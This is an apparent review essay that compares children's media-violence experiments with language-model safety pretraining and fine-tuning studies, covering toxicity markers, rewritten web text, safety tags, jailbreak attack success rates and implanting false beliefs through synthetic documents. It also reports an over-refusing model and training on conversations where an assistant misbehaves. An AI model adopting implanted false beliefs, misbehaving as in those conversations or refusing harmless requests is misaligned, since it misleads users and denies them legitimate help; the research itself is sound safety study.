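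Researchers disagree most about serious violence. In their meta-analysis, *Effects of Media Violence Exposure on Criminal Aggression*, Savage and Yancey (2008) concluded that research had not established a link between violent media and criminal violence. They also cited a study of whole populations that found lower violent crime rates where exposure was higher. If violent television strongly increased violent crime, we would expect the opposite. But places differ in many other ways, so the result does not show that violent television prevents crime.

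Anderson and colleagues argue that small effects can still matter when almost everyone watches television and the effects accumulate over years. They compare media violence with aspirin, which accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in heart attacks in a major trial but was valuable enough that the researchers stopped the trial early. By the same measure, the correlation of 0.06 for criminal violence in surveys corresponds to about 0.4% of the variation (0.06 squared). The comparison works only if media violence causes some of the criminal violence. The aspirin researchers assigned the pills at random, but in a survey, a small unmeasured difference in family life could produce a correlation of 0.06 by itself.

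A natural experiment described in the Federal Trade Commission's review provides some of the best evidence that television affects children's aggression outside the laboratory. Researchers followed 45 children in a Canadian town that was about to receive television and in two towns that already had it. Over two years, children became more aggressive in the town with new television but not in the other two. One comparison town received only Canadian public television and the other also received American channels with more violence, but their children were about equally aggressive. Television may therefore have affected children by changing how they spent their time, regardless of what they watched.

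### If the average effect is near zero

An average effect near zero does not always mean that every portrayal is harmless, because opposite effects can cancel out. In Feshbach's experiment, labeling the filmed riot as real raised children's noise settings by nearly as much as labeling it as fictional lowered them, so averaging the two groups would have shown practically no effect.

For portrayal to matter much in ordinary viewing while the average effect is near zero, some kinds of violence would have to make viewers substantially less aggressive. Suppose every violent scene counts equally, the effects simply add up, and each of the 71% of scenes without immediate punishment raises aggression by one unit. Each punished scene would then have to lower it by about 2.4 units (0.71 divided by 0.29) for the total to be zero. Walters and Parke's experiment on breaking rules is evidence against this,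 because even the punished ending left children less restrained than seeing no film did. So if the sceptics are right about the average, unpunished violence on television probably has little effect on most viewers. A small group, such as people who are already angry, could still respond strongly without changing the average much.

The same reasoning limits what a broadcaster could gain by changing a feature that only makes a harmful effect larger or smaller. If watching violent programmes has a correlation of 0.06 with serious violence and all of it is causal, removing the riskiest features could at most reduce the correlation to zero, and the possible gain is smaller if only part of it is causal.

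Imitation is a partial exception, because on the catalyst model a man who was going to attack somebody anyway might still copy the method from a film. This would not add to the number of attacks, so a survey that counted attacks would find no effect. Portrayal could influence which method he chose, for instance if the film showed that method working. To find out, researchers would have to record how people attacked each other as well as how often, and compare the details with what the attackers had watched.

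## Comments and warnings added for viewers

Parents can talk about the violence in a programme while their children watch, teachers can discuss it in class, and broadcasters can put a warning at the start. These are all annotations, because they leave the footage unchanged. One kind of comment nearly eliminated imitation in an experiment with nursery-school boys, but other comments and lessons have had no effect.

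### Condemning the attack as it happens

De Rath (1963), in *The Effects of Verbal Instructions on Imitative Aggression*, tested how adult comments affected imitation in 60 boys from a nursery school at Michigan State University. Their average age was just over four. He randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. The boys in two groups each watched a five-minute film, lent by Bandura, in which a man punches a Bobo doll, hits it with a mallet, kicks it and throws balls at it. The third group saw no film.

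De Rath sat beside each boy during the film. With one group he condemned the attack as it happened. He said that the doll had done nothing to the man, that children from their nursery school would not act that way, and that their teacher would not like it. He also warned each boy that he would have to send the boy back to nursery school if the boy behaved like the man. With the other group he described the action from time to time, as neutrally as he could.

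He then let each boy play with an electric train, rocket launchers and other exciting toys for about five minutes before taking them away, explaining that he was saving them for somebody else. After that, the boy spent 20 minutes in a room with a Bobo doll, mallets, balls and quieter toys. Half the boys had De Rath in the room with them, and half had a woman who was new to them. Hidden observers noted what each boy did in every five-second interval. These are the average numbers of aggressive acts they recorded:

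| Type of aggression | Film with neutral comments | Film with condemnation | No film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative, with De Rath in the room | 39.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Imitative, with the woman in the room | 17.6 | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| Imitative, all boys | 28.4 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Other aggression, all boys | 108.9 | 110.8 | 131.4 |

Condemnation reduced imitation by almost 90%. Nineteen of the 20 boys who heard neutral comments copied the man at least a little, compared with about a third of those who heard him condemned. The boys who saw no film also have an imitation score because some of them hit the doll with a mallet anyway. De Rath also counted partial imitation, such as using the mallet on a different toy. The averages for exact copies alone are 12.2 after neutral comments, 0.2 after condemnation and 0.7 without the film.

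On average, other kinds of aggression, such as shooting the doll with a dart gun, were about equally common in the two film groups. A parent who condemns an attack on screen may therefore stop a child from copying it without making him any less aggressive. But when the woman was in the room, boys who had heard the condemnation showed about twice as much of this other aggression as boys who had heard neutral comments (123.6 against 62.1).

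This could mean that the boys found other ways to be aggressive once De Rath had forbidden the ones in the film. But boys who had seen no film were nearly as aggressive with the woman, so the group that heard neutral comments is the unusual one. It is hard to say why those boys were so peaceful with her. Each of these smaller groups had only ten boys, so the result may be a fluke.

Unlike Bandura two years later, De Rath did not offer the boys treats for showing what the man had done, so we cannot tell from his experiment whether they had learned the attack. They probably had, and De Rath may have helped them remember it by naming some of the acts aloud.

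If the boys had learned the attack, the comments must have reduced their motivation to copy it. De Rath combined a moral judgement, an appeal to what other children and the teacher would think, and a threat, and any of these could have had that effect. A parent who only says that hitting is wrong therefore should not expect a 90% reduction.

### When the adult leaves the room

De Rath expected his comments to have more effect on the boys if he stayed in the room. But boys who had heard the condemnation rarely imitated the man in the film, whether the adult with them was De Rath or the woman, who had not made the comments. The boys with the woman may have assumed that she would enforce the same rule. Every boy had an adult in the room throughout the test, and the test began only minutes after the film, so we can't tell from this result what a boy would do by himself the next day.

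In a 1968 experiment by Hicks, children watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll while another adult, watching with them, made positive or negative comments. According to Anderson and colleagues, children were less aggressive immediately afterwards if the adult had criticised the violence than if the adult had said nothing. *The Effects of Intelligence on Responses of Young Children* (Waye, 1975) reports that Hicks also tested some children with the adult present and others with the adult absent. Children imitated the attack considerably more when the approving adult was in the room.

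This suggests that the adult's approval worked partly as permission. A child who has just heard an adult praise the attack has little reason to expect trouble for copying it while that adult is still there. Once the adult has gone, the child has to guess what the next adult will allow. Waye thought the finding was important because many children watch violent cartoons at home with adults who approve of them.

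Two other experiments, by Siegel and Kohn (1959) and by Martin, Gelfand and Hartmann (1971), produced results similar to Hicks's. Grusec's (1973) results were less consistent with his because they differed between age groups. One possible reason is that a four-year-old may learn from the adult's comment that adults object to hitting dolls, while a ten-year-old already knows this and may be more interested in whether the adult will stay.

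### What a silent adult communicates

Children may also take silence as approval. In 1999 Nathanson found that children whose parents criticised television violence, or restricted how much of it they watched, had less aggressive attitudes than other children. Children whose parents watched violent programmes with them and said nothing had more aggressive attitudes. But the parents had chosen how to behave, and those who are happy to watch violent programmes with their children may also be more tolerant of fighting at home, which could explain the difference.

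De Rath's neutral group gives the idea some support. These boys imitated the attack more than twice as often with De Rath in the room as with the woman, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. He had watched a man beat a doll and described it without objecting, so the boys may have concluded that he did not mind. They may instead have been angry with him because he had just taken away their toys. De Rath had predicted the difference for this second reason.

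If an adult's silence does encourage children, an experiment that compares criticism with silent company will exaggerate the benefit of criticism, because part of the difference will come from the silent adult making things worse. Researchers can check this by adding a group of children who watch the film alone.

An adult's criticism of a violent programme may affect more than imitation. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Horton and Santogrossi in which children who had heard such criticism were quicker to fetch an adult when other children were fighting, which could prevent injuries. In 1980 Corder-Bolz found that criticism also made children less likely to express aggressive attitudes.

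### Talking about the victim or about realism

An adult can also direct a child's attention without passing judgement. In *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement*, Nathanson and Cantor (2000) studied 351 children in the second to sixth grades, roughly 7 to 12 years old, and asked some of them to think about the feelings of the victim in a violent cartoon. Boys who watched the cartoon without this request were more inclined to be aggressive afterwards than a control group, but boys who received the request were not. Neither the cartoon nor the request affected the girls.

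The result for boys supports the idea that attention to the victim restrains viewers. The close-ups in Hartmann's film of a fist fight were meant to have the same effect. The worry about gore doesn't apply here, because Nathanson and Cantor did not have to show any injuries. The girls' result is little evidence of whether the request works for girls, because the cartoon had not made them more aggressive, so there was no increase to prevent. The experiment measured children's inclination to be aggressive, not what they did in the playground.

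Many adults would tell a frightened or excited child that a cartoon isn't real. In 1986 Singer and Singer recommended that parents comment regularly on how realistic and how justified television violence is. The evidence on whether telling children that violence is fictional makes them less aggressive is mixed. In Feshbach's riot experiment, children were less aggressive if they believed the film was fictional. But Huesmann, Eron and colleagues (1983) gave 7- and 8-year-olds a series of lessons about television and realism, and the lessons changed neither the children's attitudes nor their aggression.

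These two results may not conflict. Feshbach told children something they could not have known about one film and tested them straight afterwards. The lessons gave general information, some of which the children probably knew already, and the researchers hoped the children would apply it to every programme they saw. Telling eight-year-olds something they already know, such as that Superman cannot really fly, is unlikely to change their behaviour much.

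Comments about realism and comments about the victim may work against each other. A child has to take a cartoon fairly seriously to feel sorry for a character in it, and the title of Nathanson and Cantor's article describes their method as increasing "fictional involvement". Telling the child that nobody was hurt gives him a reason to stop caring about the victim, which could weaken one of the restraints on aggression. It may still be the right thing to say about footage that might frighten him.

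### Lessons in which children make the argument

A year after their lessons on realism had failed, Huesmann and his colleagues asked the same children to help make a video for others who had been "fooled by television or harmed by television violence". Each child presented a persuasive essay on why it is bad to imitate television violence and how television differs from real life. A randomly chosen comparison group did an unrelated activity.

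Four months later, classmates rated both groups as more aggressive than before, which is normal at that age, but the increase was significantly smaller among the children who had made the video. These children were also more likely to say that television violence was harmful and unlike real life. Anderson and colleagues link the result to earlier research in which people who had to explain why something was true came to believe it more strongly.

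Comparing the two studies can't establish whether children need to argue a point themselves instead of listening to it, because the studies also differed in other ways. The children in the second study were a year older and had already taken the lessons on realism, and their essays added a moral argument that the lessons may have lacked. The second study shows that the video project worked better than an unrelated activity. Testing whether the essays were the reason would require another group of children who listened to the same arguments without writing or presenting any.

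Linz, Fuson and Donnerstein used a similar method with college men in 1990. The men watched a documentary about the psychological effects of "slasher" films and two films about preventing rape. They then wrote essays, either about myths of sexual violence or about television's inaccurate picture of life, read them aloud on video, and watched the recordings. In a mock trial afterwards, men in both essay groups were less likely to blame a rape victim than men who had seen a neutral video or none. The study measured only attitudes, and because the control groups had neither the three films nor the essays, it doesn't show how much of the change came from each.

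In 2009 Byrne reported that, under some conditions, media-literacy lessons had made children more willing to use aggression. This is possibly because a lesson about violent television usually has to show or describe some, so children who ignore the criticism are only exposed to more violence. Anderson and colleagues had already doubted that general media literacy would help. They thought lessons should make children identify less with attackers, or see the violence as less realistic, justified or acceptable, and general teaching about how to analyse media does not try to do any of this.

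*Media and Violence* (2003), a review of such interventions, found that adults' comments could reduce the effect of violent programmes on children's aggression in some circumstances. Some longer courses had changed attitudes to media violence, but only a few had changed behaviour.

### Which part of a comment matters

| Intervention | What the adult said or asked for | What the viewer had to do | Result |
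|---|---|---|---|
| De Rath | The attack is wrong, and you may not copy it | Listen and, usually, agree | Much less imitation; other aggression about the same on average |
| Hicks | The attack is good or bad | Listen | Less aggression after criticism than after silence |
| Nathanson and Cantor | Think about the victim's feelings | Imagine | No increase in boys' aggressive tendencies |
| Huesmann and colleagues, first study | Television is not realistic | Attend lessons | No change |
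| Huesmann and colleagues, second study | Explain why copying is bad and television is unrealistic | Write and present an argument | Smaller rise in aggression over four months |

The interventions that worked all dealt with whether the violence was right or how it felt to the victim, while the one that failed dealt only with realism. This pattern fits Bandura's account of self-reproach, but it comes from five studies that also differed in the children's ages, the length of the intervention and how researchers measured aggression.

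Taking part may also matter. De Rath phrased some of his disapproval as questions, such as "You wouldn't do that, would you?", and most of the boys agreed aloud. A boy who has just said he would never hit the doll may feel he has made a promise. If so, the same words would have less effect from a television announcer, who cannot wait for an answer.

Timing seems less important. In the De Rath and Hicks studies, adults spoke during the film, but in Tannenbaum and Goranson's experiment, viewers also became less aggressive when they heard a recorded account of the boxer's death after the fight. None of these studies varied the timing while keeping the words the same. The speaker has a clearer effect when he can reward or punish the child, which may explain why Hicks found more imitation when the approving adult stayed.

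Researchers could use four groups of children to separate the effect of what a comment says from the effect of having the child explain it. Two groups would hear that the violence was not real, and two that it was wrong. In each pair, one group would only listen, and the other would also explain the point to someone else. All four groups would watch the same film, and some of the children would return a week later for a test in which they were alone. Adding a group that watched the film without comments and one that saw no film would show whether the comments removed all of the violence's effect or only part of it.

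### Warnings and the choice to watch

A warning at the start of a programme can influence whether people watch it and how they behave afterwards. In 1996 Bushman and Stack reported that warning labels can make violent programmes more attractive, which psychologists call the "forbidden fruit" effect. This finding is about the wish to watch, so a label that attracts viewers could in principle still make them less likely to copy what they see.

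There is little reason to expect this, though. De Rath told boys that they must not copy the attack. A typical warning says only that a programme contains violence or is unsuitable for children. This tells children not to watch but doesn't mention copying, and a child who sees the violence has already ignored the warning.

The Wisconsin team in the *National Television Violence Study* concentrated on how ratings and advisories affected what parents and children chose to watch. A rating that helps a parent avoid a film may make the child want to see it. The V-chip reduces this conflict by letting parents block the film, at least on televisions that have the chip.

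Testing whether a warning changes behaviour requires a different experiment from testing whether it changes a film's appeal. If children can choose what to watch, those who pick a violent film despite the warning may already be more aggressive, which could explain any aggression afterwards. To isolate the warning's effect on behaviour, researchers would have to show every child the film and decide at random who sees the warning.

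To reduce children's viewing, Robinson and colleagues (2001) gave pupils at one elementary school 18 lessons over six months, challenged them to go ten days without television, films or video games, and then encouraged them to limit themselves to seven hours of screen time a week. Compared with children at a similar school, they became less aggressive according to their classmates, and observers heard less verbal aggression from them in the playground. The two groups did not differ significantly in physical aggression or in parents' reports of aggression.

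Because the project involved only two schools, anything else that changed at one of them during the year could have produced the difference. If the project did reduce aggression, it may have done so because the children watched less, not because they reacted differently to violent scenes. The psychologist Barbara Krahé describes a stricter test, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a programme for reducing their use of violent media or to a control group, and followed them for four years. This design avoids the ethical problem of assigning young people to watch more violence, but it still tests the effect of how much violence people watch, not how they understand it.

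A broadcaster deciding whether to use a warning needs to know how it changes both the number of children who watch and the effect on each viewer. Suppose that without a warning, 40 out of 100 children would watch a film, and each viewer's aggression score would rise by 2 points, a total of 80. If a warning attracted ten more children, the rise per viewer would have to be 20% smaller, or 1.6 points (80 divided by 50), to keep the total at 80. If the warning instead put off ten of the original 40, the total would fall to 60, even if the film affected the remaining 30 as much as before.

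## Pretraining experiments with rewritten and tagged web text

A warning on a television programme can change who watches it. Experiments with labelled training text avoid this problem because developers choose every text a language model trains on. These experiments can therefore test how a label affects learning.

### Sentences marked good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on web text with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. An automatic classifier chose the marker by estimating the sentence's toxicity, which included insults, profanity and threats. The model had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on 3.32 billion tokens (words or parts of words). After training it, the researchers gave the model the "good" marker and let it write freely.

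The model trained with markers produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without them. Deleting the most toxic documents also reduced toxicity, but somewhat reduced accuracy on a reading test. Using the markers only in the last half or last tenth of training worked less well than using them throughout. One weakness is that the same classifier labelled the training text and judged the results, so it would have missed the same kinds of toxic sentence both times.

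This method, called conditional training, still teaches a model to write insults, but it raises the probability of each toxic sentence only after the "bad" marker. In Bandura's terms, it should change performance but not acquisition. When Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that provoked toxic replies, it kept finding prompts that drew more toxic replies through all ten rounds, although the replies remained much less toxic than those of the ordinary model.

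### Scoring, rewriting and tagging

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used models with 1.7 billion parameters and changed the text much more. They first had two automatic scorers rate each web page for harm from 0 to 5, and kept the higher score. A page with mild swearing scores 1, one with stereotypes or moderate violence scores 3, and one that encourages violence scores 4. Threats of violence and instructions for illegal acts score 5.

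The scale mixes what a page is about with how the page presents it. Encouragement affects the highest scores, but a page that depicts moderate violence scores 3 whether it admires the violence or condemns it. The scoring also produced many false positives. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model to check pages that the published classifier had scored 5, and the two agreed on only about 3% of them. Some of the text rated worst was therefore probably fairly harmless.

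Maini and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1-8B rewrite pages with scores from 1 to 3 in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends. They told it to keep the main ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. When they had earlier asked for summaries without explicit details, the summaries often left out important information. The finished collection contained more than 100 billion tokens.

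The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. For example, a page about breaking into computers might become a request for help with hacking. They then had Llama turn these conversations into articles that teach the moral principle behind each refusal.

Finally, they inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful text. The number of tags equaled 5% of the text's length in tokens, so a 1,000-token passage would contain about 50. Safe text contained none. Korbak's marker comes before each sentence and can influence what follows, whereas this tag appears within harmful text, and the model learns to predict when it is likely to appear.

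### The lynching postcard

The paper's example of a rewrite begins with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption says two of the Black victims are still hanging while the third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is ordinary website text, such as an invitation to comment.

In the rewrite, a child asks their mother about a picture of people hanging from trees. The mother explains that lynchings were very hurtful, that they often had to do with racism, and that everyone deserves kindness. Maini and colleagues print only the opening of the conversation, so the table compares the caption with that part alone.

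| Feature | Caption | Opening of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the violence | None | Clear condemnation |
| Motive | Not stated | Racism and lack of respect |
| Reward or approval | The postcards were popular souvenirs | Not mentioned |
| Punishment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Harm to the victims | Three people, two hanging and one on the ground | "Some people" hanging |

Based on the television research, the first three changes should reduce imitation, because they make the violence plainly unjustified and remove its popular approval. The last change could increase imitation. The mother calls lynching a painful part of history, but the rewrite shows less of what happened to the victims, and visible harm may restrain viewers.

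The new version also omits the place and the year, and adds trees that the caption doesn't mention. The caption doesn't praise the lynching or explain how to carry one out, so it gives a model little to imitate. This makes the caption a better example of how rewriting can change historical information than of how rewriting can make dangerous text safer.

### What each step added

Maini and colleagues compared the steps by pretraining models on different mixtures of text and then fine-tuning them all to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this, all the models complied with few harmful requests. Because even harmless training can weaken refusals, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on mathematics problems and then measured the attack success rate.

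| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rewrites added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| Tags added | About 8% | About −12 points |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but they appear to have trained only one model on each mixture, and two models trained on the same text might also differ by a few points.

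The researchers also write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in their own figures that step produced the smallest drop in attack success rate. The order of the steps may have affected this, because the rate had already fallen to 25.1% before they added the moral lessons, which left less harmful compliance to prevent.

Raw text, which covers harmful subjects without explaining what is wrong with them, lowered the rate by 5.0 points compared with the safest pages alone. The rewrites lowered it by 10.2 points, 5.2 more than raw text, so perhaps half of their benefit came from covering these subjects at all. This split is rough because the raw text also included the pages with scores of 4 and 5, which the researchers did not rewrite in this way.

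Even the 5.2 points can't be attributed to any one contextual feature, because a rewrite changes the moral judgement, motive, amount of detail, format, intended audience and author together. The new author is Llama, which its makers had already trained to be cautious, and a model trained on 100 billion tokens of its writing may pick up that caution whatever the text says about violence. To separate these causes, researchers could ask Llama to rewrite the same pages as conversations between parents and children without any moral comment, then add the motive, the condemnation or the victim's suffering in separate versions.

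Because the models have to decline harmful requests in the test, and the refusals show an assistant doing just that, the refusals do not test portrayal. The moral lessons come from the same conversations, so they may partly be more practice at refusing in another form.

The tags go only into harmful text, so adding them seems to mean putting back harmful pages that the previous four mixtures had left out. If so, the last step combined the effects of the tags and of more harmful text.

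The models kept most of their other abilities. They averaged 42.8% on nine standard tests after training on raw text and 42.9% after training with rewrites, refusals and moral lessons. Maini and colleagues found no rise in refusals of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But Minder and colleagues reported that the finished model refused 33.2% of harmless requests on their tests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size. When they fine-tuned its pretrained version with their own method, it refused 17.3% of harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones. Part of its apparent safety therefore came from how its developers fine-tuned it, and perhaps from refusing too much.

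### Steering the output with the tag

The tag can also control what a trained model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several possible continuations of a text and extends the most probable ones. At every step, Maini and colleagues' version first discards the half of the continuations that the tag is most likely to follow, according to the model, and then keeps the most probable of the rest.

Suppose someone asks how to injure a neighbour without being caught. With invented numbers, the model might consider four openings:

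| Opening | Probability of the opening | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "First, wait until he" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "You could start by" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "I can't help with" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "Have you tried talking" | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Ordinary beam search would favour the first opening, while the altered version discards the first two and favours the refusal. The model's parameters are the same either way, and anyone who could run it without the filter would get the harmful answer. Similarly, holding a child back may stop him from hitting the doll without changing what he has learned.

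The paper's description of the drop from 20.0% to about 8% doesn't make clear whether the model was writing in the ordinary way or with this filter on, so the filter may account for some of the drop. Maini and colleagues did test safety-trained models both ways in their main comparison, but this result is still not good evidence that the tags alone changed what the model learned.

They offer a second comparison to show that learning matters. After the mathematics training, a model trained with the tags only in fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30%, nearly four times that of the model trained with them in pretraining. But the first model had gone through "standard pretraining", and if that means raw web text, it also lacked the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons. It may be fairer to compare the reductions, from 38.8% to about 30% when the tags were added in fine-tuning and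 from 20.0% to about 8% when they were added in pretraining. Adding the tags early still has the advantage, but it is much smaller.

### Refusing a request and copying an act

All the percentages in the table of pretraining mixtures measure compliance with requests. They don't measure imitation, in which a model would reproduce conduct from its training text without being asked. Either might occur without the other. For example, a model might refuse to write a threatening letter but still start threatening people when it plays a character in a quarrel.

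The rules for scoring answers make the difference larger. In the tests used by Maini and colleagues, an answer that discusses or analyses harmful behaviour does not count as an example of it. A model trained on thousands of classroom talks about violence may answer a request for a violent threat with another classroom talk, and that answer would count as safe. Developers would probably be happy with it, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could write the threat.

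Another of their tests comes closer to imitation. Before any fine-tuning, they had models continue the beginning of a harmful passage. The standard model produced harmful text 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%. Korbak's test, in which the model wrote without a request, is closer still, although it measured toxic language and not violent conduct. Unlike the boxing experiments, neither experiment changed the features of a violent act while keeping the act the same.

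### When to begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when to introduce the same rewrites, refusals, moral lessons and tags. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced these measures at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until the measures began, the models saw only safe text.

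The best time to start depended on the test and on whether the researchers used the tag to steer the output:

| Test | Safest start without steering | Safest start with steering |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | At the start |
| After fine-tuning to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | At the start |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | At the start |
| Requests with text optimised to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

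Steering depends on the model predicting the tag accurately, so it makes sense that more practice with the tag helps. Sam and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could more easily distinguish safe from harmful text using the internal activity of models that had seen tags from the beginning, which is evidence that the tags changed what the models learned. But in ordinary generation these models were usually not the safest, so a clearer internal distinction did not necessarily lead to better behaviour.

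The researchers suggest that waiting helps because a model may absorb lessons about harm better once it has learned basic language and facts, but they did not test this. Models that started earlier also saw more safety text, so the study changed the amount as well as the timing. The researchers argue that the amount can't be the whole explanation, because more safety text did not consistently make the models safer. A stronger experiment would give every model the same amount of safety text and vary only the timing.

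A related experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) suggests that quantity may matter less than one would expect. Researchers filled the final 500 million tokens of pretraining with safety text by repeating a collection of 219 million tokens. This changed how much the model's refusals weakened when it was later trained on people's preferences between answers. A single pass through the collection produced most of the same effect.

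### Removing harmful text or keeping it

Training only on safe text gave poor safety results in both experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models. In the *Safety Pretraining* comparison, the model trained this way had the highest attack success rate. Sam and colleagues found that their safe-text model was the least safe of their four pretrained models when they did not steer the output. They also cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues suggesting that a model trained without toxic text understands harmful content less well and is more likely to comply with harmful requests.

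Research on image generators has found similar results. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), filtering the training images reduced unsafe output at first, but later fine-tuning removed part of the benefit. The model trained on filtered images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 25.3% after, an increase of 8.7 percentage points. The increase was 4.4 to 6.0 points for models whose training images included some unsafe ones.

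Other researchers have found filtering useful. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering can build safeguards that survive later attempts to remove them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering safer than relying on safeguards added by later training, because those are not yet reliable. That paper deals with dangerous abilities, and only hypothesises that its results extend to models with harmful aims.

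These results can be consistent if filtering works for some kinds of harm and not others. A model that was never trained on instructions for making a particular poison may be unable to explain how to make it, even if it doesn't refuse. But a model can probably put together an insult or a threat from ordinary language, so removing examples does little to reduce that ability and may also remove text that would have taught the model to recognise insults and threats. The threshold matters too. Maini and colleagues removed everything that scored above 0, including pages with a little mild swearing, and a developer who removed only instructions for serious crimes might get a different result.

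Researchers also disagree about how much knowledge models lose through filtering. In the timing study, models that never received the safety text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for those that received it from the start, so the rewrites may have restored facts lost to filtering. But Maini and colleagues found almost no loss from filtering. Their models scored 35.2% after training on raw text and 34.6% after training on only the safest pages, and adding rewrites lowered the score slightly to 33.0%. The two teams used similar models and much of the same text, so the large difference in their scores is hard to explain.

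At least one developer still relies on filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's safety work as filtering harmful material from the pretraining text and then training the model for safety.

### Comments in a larger model

Nobody appears to have repeated the rewriting experiment on a much larger model. The closest test is by Minder and colleagues, who trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They kept the original text of harmful pages but inserted comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which an imagined assistant reacted to the text in the first person according to a written set of values. They added the same kind of comment to an equal amount of harmless text. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way.

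Models trained on text with comments resisted attempts to get around their refusals better than models trained on untouched or filtered text. When the comments ran throughout pretraining, the models also made better choices in moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. They chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained on untouched text. In a smaller experiment, which trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 2 points. Small experiments may therefore underestimate this benefit, although commercial models are much larger than those in either experiment.

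The researchers also varied the comments used to train the smaller models. Third-person comments and plain summaries did little to make a model follow the written values, though they slightly improved its resistance to harmful requests. Like De Rath's neutral descriptions of the attack on the doll, the summaries are a useful control because they add text without a judgement. Their weak effect suggests that what a comment says matters. But the successful comments combined a moral judgement with a first-person speaker and references to the written values, so the experiment does not show which of these was responsible.

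*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a simpler kind of annotation, in which a label after every segment of text marks it as safe or unsafe and names the type of any harm. Unlike the tag in *Safety Pretraining*, these labels also appear in harmless text. A stop signal follows each unsafe label, so the model can learn to break off an answer when it detects harm. Comparing these labels with full comments on the same pages could show whether the explanation adds anything to the warning.

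The larger experiment conflicts with *Safety Pretraining* on whether pretraining measures protect refusals during later training. Maini and colleagues found that their full set of measures did so during the mathematics training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on chemistry, compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and including comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. This may be because their pretraining text contained comments but no practice refusals. Mixing 3,000 examples from the earlier safety training into 60,000 chemistry examples brought compliance back to about 2% in every model, including those pretrained without comments.

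## Fine-tuning experiments with warnings and justifications

Developers can also add warnings during fine-tuning, after a model has learned most of what it knows. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on false stories, each with a clear statement that it was false. The models still came to treat the stories as true.

The researchers invented six claims and trained a separate model on each. One was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another was that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python.

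They built on a method that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had used in *Believe It or Not* to implant false beliefs. An AI system writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, as if the false claim were true. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might use the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models trained this way often defended their new beliefs in a debate. The team had noticed that a disclaimer at the top of the documents did not prevent models from adopting the beliefs.

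Mayne and colleagues used much heavier warnings. Each document began and ended with several sentences saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. In one version, they also put reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They then asked each model 50 questions about the claim it was trained on and counted the answers that treated the claim as true.

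| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No training on the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings to read, but no training on them | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

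The first four figures come from Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than those in the pretraining experiments. Training without warnings raised belief in the claims by 89.9 points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by only 3.8 points. The model mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt, so it could interpret the warnings. In training, wording such as "Ed Sheeran did not win" was far more effective at preventing belief than a separate sentence stating that the story of his victory was false.

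Labeling documents as fiction, or as having only a 3% chance of being true, also failed to prevent belief. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to more than 97% with every label the researchers tried. In Feshbach's riot experiment, by contrast, children who thought the film was fictional were less aggressive than those who thought it was real.

### Warnings about bad behaviour

Holding a belief about the Olympics is very different from imitating behavior, so the researchers also tested conduct. They wrote conversations in which an AI assistant misbehaved, and began each with a warning not to respond that way. Qwen3-30B misbehaved about as often after training on these conversations as it did after training on the same ones without warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to those in the training data, and some other models did not show it.

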